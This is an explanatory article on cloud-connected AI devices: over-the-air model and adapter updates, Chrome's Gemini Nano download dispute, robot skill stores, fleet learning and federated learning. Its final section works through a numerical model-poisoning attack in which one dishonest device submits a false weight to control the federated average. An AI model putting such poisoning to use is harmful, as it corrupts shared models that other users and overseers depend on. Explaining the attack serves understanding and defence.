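# Cloud-connected AI devices: downloaded knowledge, remote upgrades and their safety risks

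## What is a cloud-connected AI device, and which parts of it can be changed remotely?

A cloud-connected AI device is a physical product that runs artificial intelligence software and exchanges data with the cloud, meaning remote computers in data centres that belong to its maker or another company. Phones, cars, household robots and many medical devices fit this description. The connection gives a device more computing power and information than it has on its own, and lets the maker keep changing the device after the sale. An over-the-air (OTA) update is a change to a device's software, model or settings that arrives over a network. The update channel consists of the servers, cryptographic keys, network links and on-device programs that deliver these updates.

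Remote updates repair faults and close security holes without a trip to a workshop. They can also leave a device different from the one that a regulator approved or that its owner learned to use. How different depends on which parts a company can reach remotely and how much of its work the device does itself. *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Kehoe, Patil and colleagues, 2015) covers any robot that relies on data or code from a network, and so does not carry all its sensing, computing and memory on board. A phone that sends difficult questions to a server relies on a network in the same way.

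### Models on the device and in the cloud

The AI in such a device is a model, a program that turns an input (a photograph, a spoken request) into an output (a label, a sentence, a movement of an arm). Programmers train the model on examples instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model weights, or parameters. The weights determine what the model does, so replacing them replaces the model, even if the app around it looks the same. Running a trained model on a new input is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, so a device does not learn from use unless its maker has added a way for it to do so.

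An on-device model is stored on the device and runs on its chips. A cloud model runs on a server, and the device sends it a request and waits for the reply. On-device models are much smaller. In June 2026 Apple described a family of five models, two for its devices and three for servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion weights. The larger has 20 billion, but the device keeps most of them in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. The leading cloud models have hundreds of billions of weights or even trillions, according to *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how device and cloud models work together. Makers also compress on-device models heavily. Apple's previous generation used 2 bits per weight, according to its *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). At that rate, 3 billion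 weights take up about three quarters of a gigabyte.

Neither a model on a server nor a model on the device suffices alone. A drone may lose its connection, a robot arm cannot wait for a reply from a data centre before it stops, and hospitals may have to keep patients' data on site. But a phone has limited memory and battery power, and a model small enough to fit does worse on complex tasks. Many products are therefore hybrids, in which the device handles simple requests and passes hard ones to a server. Apple reserves its strongest server model for jobs such as complex reasoning and multi-step work with other software.

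It is difficult to tell simple requests from hard ones before a model has tried to answer them, and a request's length is a poor guide. Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to sort them. A small separate program can predict which model will give the best result for the cost of each request. Or engineers can train the on-device model to attempt each request first and pass it on if its own working looks unreliable, which takes more computing but sorts more accurately. *Routing Without Training* (2026) describes a third method that needs no extra training. The software gives the local model the same request in several different wordings and keeps the local answer if the responses agree. Otherwise, it sends the request to the cloud.

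The sorter's choice also depends on the network, which makes the device harder to predict. The same request may go to the server over a fast connection and stay on the device over a congested one, so an owner who repeats a question in a lift, where the signal is weak, may get an answer from a different model.

### The layers a company can change

A company can remotely replace other parts of a device besides its models. The table lists eight layers, roughly from the hardware upwards.

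| Layer | What it is | Who changes it | Can the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Low-level software that runs a chip, motor or sensor | Device maker or parts supplier | Sometimes, from a restart or a new version number |
| Operating system | Software that manages the hardware and runs the apps | Device maker or system supplier | Usually, from a prompt and a restart |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the on-device model | Supplier of the system, browser or app | Rarely; storage use may rise for a while |
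| Adapters | Small files of extra weights that specialise the model | Model supplier or app developer | Almost never |
| Instructions and settings | Standing text that accompanies each request; filters, limits and switches | Device maker or app developer | Only if someone announces it |
| Stored knowledge | Maps, object descriptions, reference data | Device maker or data supplier | Sometimes, for instance on a map screen |
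| Downloaded skills | Programs or learned routines for a task | Device maker, skill developer or owner | Yes for a new skill, seldom for a revision |
| Cloud model | The model on a server that the device calls | Company that runs the server | Only from the device's behaviour |

Owners know the first two layers best, but Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that firmware on small devices may go unpatched for long periods and accumulate weaknesses. An operating-system update can also include changes to other layers. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a page for app developers, lists a new on-device language model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and another with iOS 27 in June. Both times Apple told developers to test their apps' prompts again, since the model changes when a person updates the system. The February release also revised the safety filters so that they would block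 harmless material less often. People who installed iOS 26.4 knew they were getting a new operating system, but they could much more easily miss that the update also changed the language model behind their apps and its filters.

Model weights can change without a system update. Google's Chrome browser runs a language model, Gemini Nano, on laptops and desktop computers, and Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the model is installed and updated. The first time a website or feature needs the model, Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and chooses a larger or smaller version accordingly, so two people with the same browser may have different models. After that, Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts. It downloads the complete file in the background while the old model keeps working, then switches to the new model without a pause, starting with the next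 request. Websites cannot check which version is in use, but users can do so on a little-known internal page in Chrome.

In *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Ellis (2025) asked on a developers' mailing list whether users could tell which model version Chrome had downloaded, or install an older one. Thomas Steiner of Google replied that users will not know when an update has happened, that Google withholds the version from websites "on purpose", and that nobody can stay on an older model. Chrome therefore does not allow version pinning, the practice of keeping a chosen version until the user decides to change it.

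Owners can sometimes see signs of a remote change. On Android phones, a system service called AICore manages the model for every app that uses it. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that after an update the phone keeps both the old and the new model for up to three days, which takes up extra storage but lets the phone instantly roll back to the old one if the new one fails. Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage* reported that some users had seen the service take up as much as 11 gigabytes, and it showed a weather app displaying the message "Gemini Nano updating". In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome had placed a file of about 4 gigabytes on computers without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file existed and that it came back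 within minutes of being deleted. Google answered that the model supports security features such as scam detection, and that since February it had been rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model permanently. Hanff had missed the switch. In each of these cases people noticed a large file. A change in the model's behaviour that left the file the same size would have been much harder to notice.

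Adapters are smaller and so even easier to overlook. To make one, a developer freezes the model's original weights, inserts small additional sets of numbers throughout the model, and trains only those, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. The result takes up about 160 megabytes, and many apps can share one base model while each loads its own adapter. An adapter works only with the model version it was made for, so a new base model requires new adapters. Chrome checks for new adapter files every day. A company can also take adapters away. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for the version to match system 27 and learned that Apple had stopped supporting such adapters. An app that depended on one needs another method once its users move to the new system.

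A developer can change a language model's instructions by editing as little as one sentence. These instructions are standing text, such as "answer briefly" or "never pick up a knife", that the model receives with every request. For apps that combine on-device and cloud models, Google's *Gemini Nano* recommends keeping sensitive instructions on the server, where outsiders cannot easily read them. The developer can then rewrite them for every user at once without changing a file on any phone. Knowledge and skills matter more for machines that move. A delivery robot with a new map may take another route even though its weights are the same. A robot can also gain a new ability, such as opening dishwashers, by downloading a routine from its maker or from a shared library like the research project RoboEarth.

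### When nothing on the device has changed

Unlike the other seven layers, the cloud model isn't on the device. Suppose an inspector copies a phone's entire storage in March and again in April, and the copies are identical. The phone may still behave differently in April if the company that runs the server has replaced the model there. By examining the phone, the inspector can establish what its on-device model will do, but only where it sends the requests that leave the phone.

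The effect of a new cloud model depends on how the work is divided between the device and the cloud. If a device sends a share *s* of its requests to the cloud, and the new model gives a materially different result on a fraction *d* of those, then *s* × *d* of all requests come out differently. For example, if a fifth of requests go to the cloud and the results differ on 15% of them, 3% of all requests are affected. Even a small percentage can matter for safety, because a hybrid sends its hard requests to the cloud, and in a robot or a car those are likely to include many of the safety-critical ones.

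The model that a feature uses can also change without a new version. Chrome deletes its local model when the computer runs low on disk space, even in the middle of a session, and Google offers app developers a tool that sends requests to a cloud model whenever the on-device model is unavailable. In an app with this kind of fallback, low disk space can switch the same feature to a different model.

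A company that finds a dangerous fault in a cloud model can correct it at once for the whole fleet (all the devices it can update), including devices whose owners ignore update prompts. It could also keep dated versions of the model available so that a device maker can stay on one it has tested. This protects the maker from unexpected changes, but it protects the owner only if the maker tells them about those changes.

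### From remote brains to household robots

Engineers were separating machines' bodies from their computing well before anyone spoke of the cloud. The handbook chapter *Networked Robots* traces networked robots back to remotely controlled devices. In the 1990s the Japanese roboticist Masayuki Inaba built robots whose "brain" was a separate computer that communicated with the body by wireless. Inaba (1997), in *Remote-Brained Robots*, explained that the aim was to let a robot use large parallel computers and to test in the real world AI methods that had previously worked only in simulation. James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. Kuffner (2010), in *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, proposed shared maps, a database of skills and an "app store" for robots. He listed "less need for software pushes/updates" among the benefits, since the improvements would take place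 on the server. Making changes there also makes the cloud layer hard to inspect.

Cars, by contrast, receive updates to their onboard software. Tesla began sending these over the air to its Model S in 2012. Language models began running on devices in the 2020s. According to Google, Gemini Nano ran through AICore only on the Pixel 8 Pro and Samsung's S24 phones in May 2024. AICore is now available on devices with Android 14 or later, though the features vary by device. One reason for moving models back onto devices is the delay in communicating with the cloud, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Recent Trends in Cloud Robotics Architectures and Applications* called the central issue in cloud robotics.

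Household robots combine both routes. 1X planned to deliver its humanoid robot NEO to American homes by the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that it would not be fully autonomous at first and that human operators would steer it. Its hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, pointed out that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. A robot like this is partly controlled by a remote person, and the company can later replace that person with a model without changing the hardware.

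A hypothetical robot of this type shows how the layers interact. Its owner tells it to clear the table. A vision model on the device identifies the objects, a stored library supplies the right grip for each, and a cloud model plans the order of the steps. The robot loads the plates into the dishwasher and leaves the glasses on the table.

On Tuesday night the maker sends out a revised object library with a gentler grip for thin glass, but the owner's app shows no change. On Thursday, while the robot is charging, it receives new vision weights, and the app displays a new version number. The robot can now recognise frosted and painted glasses that it used to miss. On Saturday the company that runs the planning model replaces it with a better one, without sending anything to the robot that day. The new model's plans for clearing the table include the glasses.

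On Sunday the owner repeats Monday's instruction word for word, and the robot puts a hand-painted glass in the dishwasher. The owner blames the vision model because Thursday's change to it is the only change they have seen. Restoring the old vision weights would keep the painted glass out of the dishwasher, because the robot would again fail to recognise it, but the robot would still put the clear glasses in.

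Three layers with two versions each make eight combinations, and this robot has run four of them in a week. A neighbour's robot that was switched off from Tuesday afternoon until Sunday would start up with a fifth: the old library, the old weights and the new planner. If the maker tested each change only with the newest versions of the other layers, it never tested this combination.

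## How does a device download knowledge and skills and keep them locally?

The robot in the last example received its new object library and its new vision weights on different nights because it downloads them separately. Devices download four main kinds of material: facts and maps, whole model files, adapters, and packaged skills. They keep local copies so they can work when the network is slow or missing. But a local copy stays the same when the kitchen, the other software or the robot's hardware changes, so the device may act on outdated information.

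### Facts and maps

A manufacturer can't preload everything a robot needs to know about its surroundings, such as where the fridge is in a particular kitchen. RoboEarth, a four-year EU-funded project that began in late 2009, was an early attempt to let robots get such information from one another. In Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013), the RoboEarth researcher Markus Waibel described the aim as something like a "Wikipedia for robots", an online database that robots both read from and write to. Payne (2014) reported in *RoboEarth tested in life-like scenario* that the project ended with four robots serving drinks and doing other tasks in a mock hospital room.

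RoboEarth's database held maps, models of objects, and "action recipes", which are step-by-step descriptions of tasks. According to the project's overview, a robot starting a task downloads whatever the database has on the task and the place. It adapts this to its own hardware, improves on it while working, and may then upload what it has learned for other robots to use.

The translation works because a recipe refers only to general skills, such as "move to" or "grasp", and each robot has its own program for each skill. A robot with wheels that roll sideways and one that has to turn first can both follow an instruction to move to the bed, because each robot's own software determines how it drives there. Waibel noted that raw records of a robot's movements, and the settings of its sensors and motors, are often too specific to one machine to transfer this way. Maps, object models and descriptions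 of how a door swings did transfer between different robots.

The team first tested the cycle in a 6-by-8-metre maze divided into 48 squares. It used football robots from universities in Stuttgart and Eindhoven, which had different wheels and software, so neither type could run the other's code. The team gave both types the same five skills: moving one metre forwards, backwards, left or right, and detecting a blocked square.

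The robots took turns. The first one moved at random from the starting square until it reached the target. As it moved, it used a standard learning method called Q-learning to fill in a table of 192 numbers, which estimated how good each of the four moves was from each of the 48 squares. Every move that fell short of the target carried a small penalty, so long routes scored worse than short ones. When the robot reached the target, it updated the whole table and uploaded it. The next robot downloaded the latest table, used it to choose its moves, and uploaded an improved version. After several rounds the numbers stabilized, and every robot could then take the shortest path.

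The experiment showed that machines with different bodies could build one piece of knowledge together. It was an easy case, though, because the maze did not change between runs. If someone had moved a wall, robots following the table would have headed into a blocked square until enough of them had relearned the route.

The second experiment allowed for changes in the hospital room. In January 2011 AMIGO, a robot from Eindhoven, received the written command to serve a drink to a patient. It had basic skills for moving and gripping but no knowledge of the room. It downloaded the recipe for the task, a map, the approximate positions of objects from earlier trials, and models of the cupboard, the bed and the bottle. The software treated the positions as a first guess, so the robot started looking for the bottle where an earlier robot had last seen it and used its own cameras to check the position.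 Once it had detected one side of the bed, it could use the downloaded dimensions to work out how much floor the whole bed covered.

In a third experiment, a robot arm with accurate sensors learned how a cupboard door swings and uploaded the hinge's position and the door's width. A second arm with poorer sensors downloaded these figures and opened the door by following a path calculated in advance, without correcting it on the way. This method lets a cheaper robot do the work of a better one, but it removes the check that protected AMIGO. If someone had rehung the door on the other side, the second arm would have pulled in the wrong direction.

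The faster the world changes, the sooner a device's locally stored knowledge becomes outdated. Suppose that 1% of the objects on a hospital's map move each day and that a robot downloads a new map once a week. By the end of the week, about 7% of the positions are wrong. Daily downloads would reduce this to about 1%, but only if the robot has a connection every day and someone keeps the server's map up to date. Walls move less often than bottles, so a designer can let a device use old information about walls for much longer.

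Without a connection, a robot can still navigate a building whose map it has stored, but it can't look up an object it has never encountered or learn that another robot has just found a corridor blocked. The RoboEarth team cautioned that extra information does not automatically make a robot perform better. It also expected shared data to worsen safety and privacy problems, though in 2011 it considered these minor compared with the technical difficulties.

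### Whole model files

A model file is much larger than a map or a recipe. Its size depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits the file uses for each one. There are 8 bits in a byte, so

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The larger version would use a lot of a phone's storage and an even larger share of its working memory.

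Chrome's Gemini Nano comes in versions of about 2 billion and 4 billion weights, in a file of roughly 4 gigabytes. If the file held only the larger version's weights, it would have about 8 bits for each. According to Google, once a website starts the download, Chrome continues it in the background even if the user closes the tab, and picks up where it left off after a lost connection. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes the next time it is opened, if that is within 30 days.

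Updates to many programs contain only the parts that have changed. Google sends the complete model each time because the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying the differences would be slow. A computer may therefore hold both the old and new versions, about 8 gigabytes in total, until the new one takes over. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reported in August that Google's help page now listed a requirement of about 20 gigabytes of free space, though the installed models still took up about 4.

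A model's knowledge dates from its training. Unlike a map, a model has no individual entries that the maker can correct. To change what it has learned, the maker has to train it further and send out new weights, so it makes sense to keep short-lived facts, such as opening hours and road closures, in a separate store that the model can read from.

Once the file is on the device, the model can run without a connection, but other AI features in the same product may still need one.

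### The dispute over Chrome's download

In May 2026 Alexander Hanff complained about how this file arrives. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit, in which a program opened websites one after another and stayed on each for five minutes. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. Six days later the profile contained 4 gigabytes of model weights.

Hanff then looked up the date in a log that the Mac's operating system keeps of every file created, moved or deleted. According to That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, Hanff's account of the test, Chrome created the model's folder on the afternoon of 24 April and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's records showed the same version number as the log. They also showed that the browser had measured the computer's graphics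 memory and registered the large model along with four smaller ones, which Hanff identified as models for filtering text and routing requests. The version number began with 2025.8.8, and if that is a date, the model was already more than eight months old when Chrome installed it.

This is strong evidence that Chrome can install the model without any action by a person, but it doesn't establish what started the download. Hanff attributes it to a background-download setting that Google had switched on for the profile. According to Google's documentation, however, a website can sometimes start the download on a new profile with scam detection active, just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's program was visiting websites at the time, so one of them may have done this. Either way, the user would have seen no request for permission.

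Not every computer receives the file. Engadget's reporter found it on one Mac but not on a second or on a colleague's laptop. It appeared on the reporter's own laptop after an update to Chrome 148.

Windows users told Hanff that the file kept coming back after they deleted it, though Hanff did not test this. Engadget's reporter saw the same thing on a Mac. In an earlier complaint, from October 2025, a user had turned off every Gemini Nano setting they could find and deleted the folder, but Chrome downloaded the model again. Steiner (2025) replied to this user in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*. Google's documentation says that Chrome "does not automatically re-download the model" in cases where Chrome itself has removed it, for instance to free up space. Deleting the file by hand does not change the setting that makes Chrome install it.

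Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that users could turn the model off in Chrome's settings, after which it "will no longer download or update". But not everyone had that setting by May. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) found the setting on a Windows computer with Chrome 147 but not on a MacBook with the same version. The article also noted that Google advises web developers to tell users how long such downloads will take.

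Hanff's main objection is that Google should have asked first, so even a switch that everyone could find would not have satisfied him. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff argues that this exception cannot apply because Chrome works without the model, though his is one privacy specialist's view and not a ruling. Google's off switch supports his argument, since people who use it still have a working browser. But Google warns beside the switch that features such as scam detection might stop working, and it could argue that people expect a browser to protect them from scams. The outcome depends on whether the model counts as part of Chrome, like the security lists that Chrome also downloads in the background,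 or as a separate product.

Google's other defence was that a local model can check for scams "without sending your data to the cloud". A few days after the first article, That Privacy Guy reported that a similar assurance had disappeared from the description of the switch in Chrome's settings. Hanff suggested that either the assurance had been wrong, Google was about to change how the feature worked, or its lawyers did not want to be bound by the wording. These are guesses, and Google was still giving journalists the assurance that week.

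Users can easily misjudge which features are local. Hanff noted that the most visible AI feature in Chrome 147, an address bar button labelled "AI Mode", sends what people type to Google's servers and does not use the downloaded model. The local model serves less prominent features, such as help with writing in a text box. Someone offline could therefore have the 4-gigabyte model on their laptop and still be unable to use AI Mode. Websites can also use a local model that the owner doesn't know about. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security company Trend Micro's AI division, TrendAI, warns that any secure website can run the installed model any number of times without asking the user or showing that the model is in use.

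Sending the file over the network also uses energy. Hanff estimated that sending it once to 500 million computers would cause about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The number of computers is an assumption, because Google does not publish it, and estimates of the energy needed per gigabyte vary widely. Each new version is a complete download, so every update causes further emissions.

### Adapters

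An adapter avoids most of this downloading. Chrome's adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers that multiply the numbers passing through the model. For a matrix W, the adapter supplies two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the device uses

W' = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 has a matrix B with 3,000 rows and 32 columns, and a matrix A with 32 rows and 3,000 columns. Each holds 96,000 numbers, for a total of 192,000, or about 2% of the number in W. Multiplying B by A gives a 3,000 by 3,000 table of corrections, one for each number in W.

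This saving limits how far the adapter can change the model, because the corrections are not independent of one another. A condenses the 3,000 numbers that enter the matrix into 32, and B expands those 32 back to 3,000, so everything the adapter does has to pass through 32 numbers. That is often enough for a single task such as proofreading. A higher rank gives the adapter more freedom but makes the file larger. At rank 1,500 the adapter would hold 9 million numbers, as many as W itself, so it would save no space.

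A complete adapter that added the same 2.1% to a model of 3 billion weights would hold roughly 64 million numbers, or 128 megabytes at 16 bits each. Apple's adapters are similar in size, at about 160 megabytes.

When a website calls a feature that needs an adapter, Chrome downloads that adapter together with the base model. It does not download adapters for other features in advance, so someone who has never used a proofreading feature may have the base model on their laptop and still be unable to proofread offline. If Chrome deletes the base model, it keeps the adapters for another 30 days, although they don't work without the base model.

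An adapter becomes outdated as soon as the base model changes. Suppose a weight in the old model is 0.5 and the adapter adds 0.2, because training found that 0.7 worked best for the task. If that weight is already 0.7 in the new model, the old adapter would raise it to 0.9. The same thing would happen to millions of other weights. The computer can still add the matrices if they have the same shape, so the software might not crash, and the only sign of the mistake might be worse answers. The software therefore has to check that the adapter was made for the installed version of the base model.

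### Packaged skills

A packaged skill resembles an app, and usually the owner chooses to install it. In 2013 Waibel doubted that an app store would drive cloud robotics, since a store needs many users and developers who share one type of machine. By 2025 the Chinese company Unitree was selling more humanoid robots than any other company, and many users and developers shared its G1 model.

Unitree began a public test of its store on 13 December 2025 and opened it as UniStore on 7 May 2026. The store offers "actions". *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, published by RoboStore, which sells Unitree's robots, describes an action as a packaged program containing a fixed sequence of movements and the logic that controls them. The first three were a set of playful gestures, a twist dance and a Bruce Lee routine. The Bruce Lee routine combines recordings of human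 movement with algorithms that control the robot's dynamics, according to Liao (2025) in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot*. When the store opened in May, its actions included dancing, boxing and striding, CnTechPost reported in *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*.

To install an action, the owner connects the robot to a phone app and selects the action, and Unitree's servers then send the package to the robot. The owner can start it from the app, just like the robot's built-in movements. Users can also upload actions they have trained themselves and share data recorded on real robots for others to train on. eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) lists "labor movements" among the kinds of action people can share, so the store could expand beyond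 entertainment. A competitor, AgiBot, had introduced a similar platform, Link Craft, two months before the test began.

RoboEarth's recipes left each robot to work out its own movements, whereas these action packages contain the movements themselves and run only on the models they were made for. A kick that depends on exact timing and balance would be hard to perform any other way, but such a package is more sensitive to changes in the robot. UniStore sets a minimum version for the robot's system software, which excludes software that is too old but not software that is too new. If Unitree later changes how the robot keeps its balance, the updated robot would still meet the requirement for a dance from the previous year, though the dance's developer never tested it with the new system. Worn joints or a replacement hand could cause the same problem without any change in the software.

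The robot stores the movements, so it should not need a cloud model to perform them. Browsing the store and installing a new action require a connection. Developers can upload new versions of their actions, but RoboStore does not explain whether robots that already have an action update automatically. This matters to an owner who has watched a routine once and cleared enough space for it, because a new version might move differently.

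Little is publicly known about how Unitree checks what developers submit. RoboStore's outline of the developer manual covers package structure, required components, version management and uploading, but doesn't mention any safety test or review by Unitree. Neither do the other three accounts of the store, though Unitree may carry out checks that none of these sources describes. Owners can learn from the compatibility label only which robots can run an action, not how much room a kick needs, what the robot will do if a child walks into its path, or whether anyone has looked for malicious code in the package.

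## What does a device send back, and how does a fleet learn from it?

Devices also send their makers telemetry, which is data about a device's state, surroundings or use. Makers use it to find faults and train new models. Devices record unusual events, and the maker selects and labels the useful recordings, trains the model on them, and sends the new weights to the whole fleet.

### Which events a car sends

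A car's cameras record far more than its maker could transmit or store. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, its cars may generate telemetry and diagnostic logs continuously while in use, and more data after events such as a collision or a software failure. Tesla collects video clips, which may be several megabytes each, only in limited situations, and owners have to opt in to what it calls "Fleet Learning". A low battery or a poor connection can limit what a car sends, so the data may not show an entire event.

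A simple sensor can detect a collision, but it is harder for a car to notice a scene that engineers want more examples of, such as a ladder lying in the road. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent by Andrej Karpathy, describes a way to find such scenes. The car's neural network already processes the camera images, and a small additional program called a trigger classifier uses the network's intermediate results to score each scene. The car uses the score to decide whether to send part of its sensor data.

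Suppose a car comes across a ladder once in every 100,000 hours of driving, and a million cars each drive for an hour a day. The fleet then encounters about ten ladders a day. If the classifier checks every minute of driving, recognises nine of the ten ladders, and wrongly selects one in every 100,000 other minutes, the maker receives 9 useful clips and about 600 useless ones. At 5 megabytes each, the clips take up about 3 gigabytes, and a few people could sort them in a day. Without the classifier, they would have to find ten minutes of video among 60 million. But the classifier finds only what engineers have thought to look for. If nobody has imagined a danger, the maker will learn of it only if it causes a crash or some other event that the car reports.

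Engineers then have to decide which recordings to label first. Ideally they would choose the ones that improve the car's driving most, but measuring this would mean retraining the model separately for each recording. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for training driving models, uses four rougher measures instead: how serious the failure was, how well the existing data cover similar scenes, how much models disagree about the scene, and how much the labelling will cost.

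### How recordings become a new driving model

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has automated much of this work. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI model called the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor driving. For each case, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre and uses it as training data. It then tests the retrained driving model in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo sends the new model to its cars only after a separate safety review.

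The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, so they may share its blind spots. If that model mistakes a certain kind of trailer for open road, the Critic might not flag a car that drives too close to one. Waymo acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". Waymo also uses feedback from passengers and local residents, who could notice what all three models miss.

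Tesla relies more on its customers' cars. By early 2026 it had collected data from over 9 billion miles of human-supervised driving, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) compares the two approaches. Tesla's fleet encounters a wider range of real conditions, but its tests are hard to reproduce. Waymo can run an old and a new model through the same simulated scene, though simulation is expensive to scale and adapts less well to real roads. Waymo also argues that a company learns less from supervised miles than from driverless ones, because a human driver may handle a difficult situation without noticing. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible, since a driver who brakes early prevents the car from recording what its model would have done.

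### Robots that share experience

The football robots in RoboEarth's maze shared a table of 192 numbers. In 2016, Google researchers had robots share neural networks. For their paper *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, 6 to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick up household objects over two months. The robots labelled the attempts themselves, counting a grasp as successful if the fingers had not closed completely, or if photographs taken before and after the robot let go showed that an object had dropped back into the bin. The model failed on 47.5% of its grasps of unfamiliar objects when trained on roughly the first eighth of the data, and on 17.5% when trained on all of it. Part of this improvement may have come from better data, because the later attempts succeeded more often.

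Later that year, *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) described three further experiments. In one, the robots sent records of their actions to a server, which used them to improve a shared network, and each robot regularly downloaded a copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) reports that two robots using this method learned to pull open a door in about 2.5 hours without a human demonstration, and that the final model succeeded in all 20 trials.

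In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) gave each of four robots its own door to practise on. The shared model could open an unfamiliar door in most positions, and still succeeded about half the time when the team moved a robot's camera by 4 or 5 centimetres. A model trained with one robot and one door failed both tests. The computers beside the robots kept the bulky camera recordings and sent only weight changes to the central server.

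Ten years later, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. In one of the five tasks, a robot had to put a phone and four accessories into a box and close it. Human demonstrations and corrections first brought the shared model to a success rate of 79.2%. The robots then practised without human guidance, while operators reset the tables and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

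When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched all the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It used the ten closest matches more often in training, and the robots never imitated the failed attempt itself. If one robot kept catching the charger on the edge of the box, the software would train the model more on recordings of other robots that had put the charger in from a similar position.

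With 96 robots, the success rate rose to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed any data. People steering the robots by remote control managed 75%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the number of robots mattered. With 16 robots the rate reached 86.7%, and with eight the model became worse than it had been at the start. When 16 robots instead trained on successful attempts chosen at random, the rate fell to 64.2%, so a fleet can get worse by learning from its own successes.

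These robots worked at one site under supervision, and each model learned only one task. A typical attempt at packing the phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data. The robots made 9,834 attempts in one day, or about 15 terabytes, and sent the recordings over a dedicated fast link. A home connection that uploads 1 megabyte per second would take 26 minutes to send one recording, but each robot produced a new one about every four minutes.

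The model ran on cloud servers, so the robots did not need to download new weights. The robots in AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) do download them, usually within seconds or tens of seconds, and switch to the new version between attempts. This lets them correct mistakes quickly but leaves no time for a safety review like Waymo's before each new version controls a robot's arms.

### Training on the device

In all these driving and robot systems except that of Yahya and colleagues, recordings go to a central server. This is central training. In federated learning, each device trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages are often private. The server sends the current weights to a random selection of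 phones. Each phone trains for a while on its own data and returns its new weights, and the server averages them:

new weights = sum over devices of (n_k ÷ n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across all participating devices. A device with more data therefore has more influence on the average. Devices can instead send only the changes to their weights, because adding the average change to the old weights gives the same result.

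Suppose that one weight in the current model is 0.50 and three devices take part. Device A has 200 examples and arrives at 0.60, B has 300 and arrives at 0.70, and C has 500 and arrives at 0.54. The new weight is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.60

The server does the same for every other weight and sends the new model out for the next round.

The devices must all start from the same version of the model. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two models gave a better model than either when both had started from the same weights, but a much worse one when they had started from different random weights. A phone that missed the last update therefore has to download it before it can contribute.

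Federated learning doesn't always save data traffic. One of the models in the 2016 tests had 1.7 million weights, or about 7 megabytes at 32 bits each. A modern AI model on a phone can take up several gigabytes, so sending all its weights can use far more data than sending a few video clips. For models of this size, it makes more sense to train and send only an adapter.

Federated learning also works best when normal use of the device supplies the labels. A phone keyboard's prediction of the next word can be checked against what the user types, but someone has to judge whether a robot packed a box correctly. With central training, the maker can watch the recording, correct a wrong label and reuse the data for a different model. It can't do this with federated learning, because it receives only numerical updates to the model.

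### One dishonest device

The server cannot check which data produced those numbers, so anyone who controls a participating device can send false ones. This is called model poisoning. Suppose that A's owner wants the new weight to be −1 and can guess roughly what B and C will send. A sends −7.4 instead of 0.60:

0.2 × (−7.4) + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.54 = −1.00

A has only a fifth of the data but determines the result. It could also report more examples than it has, which would increase its weight in the average.

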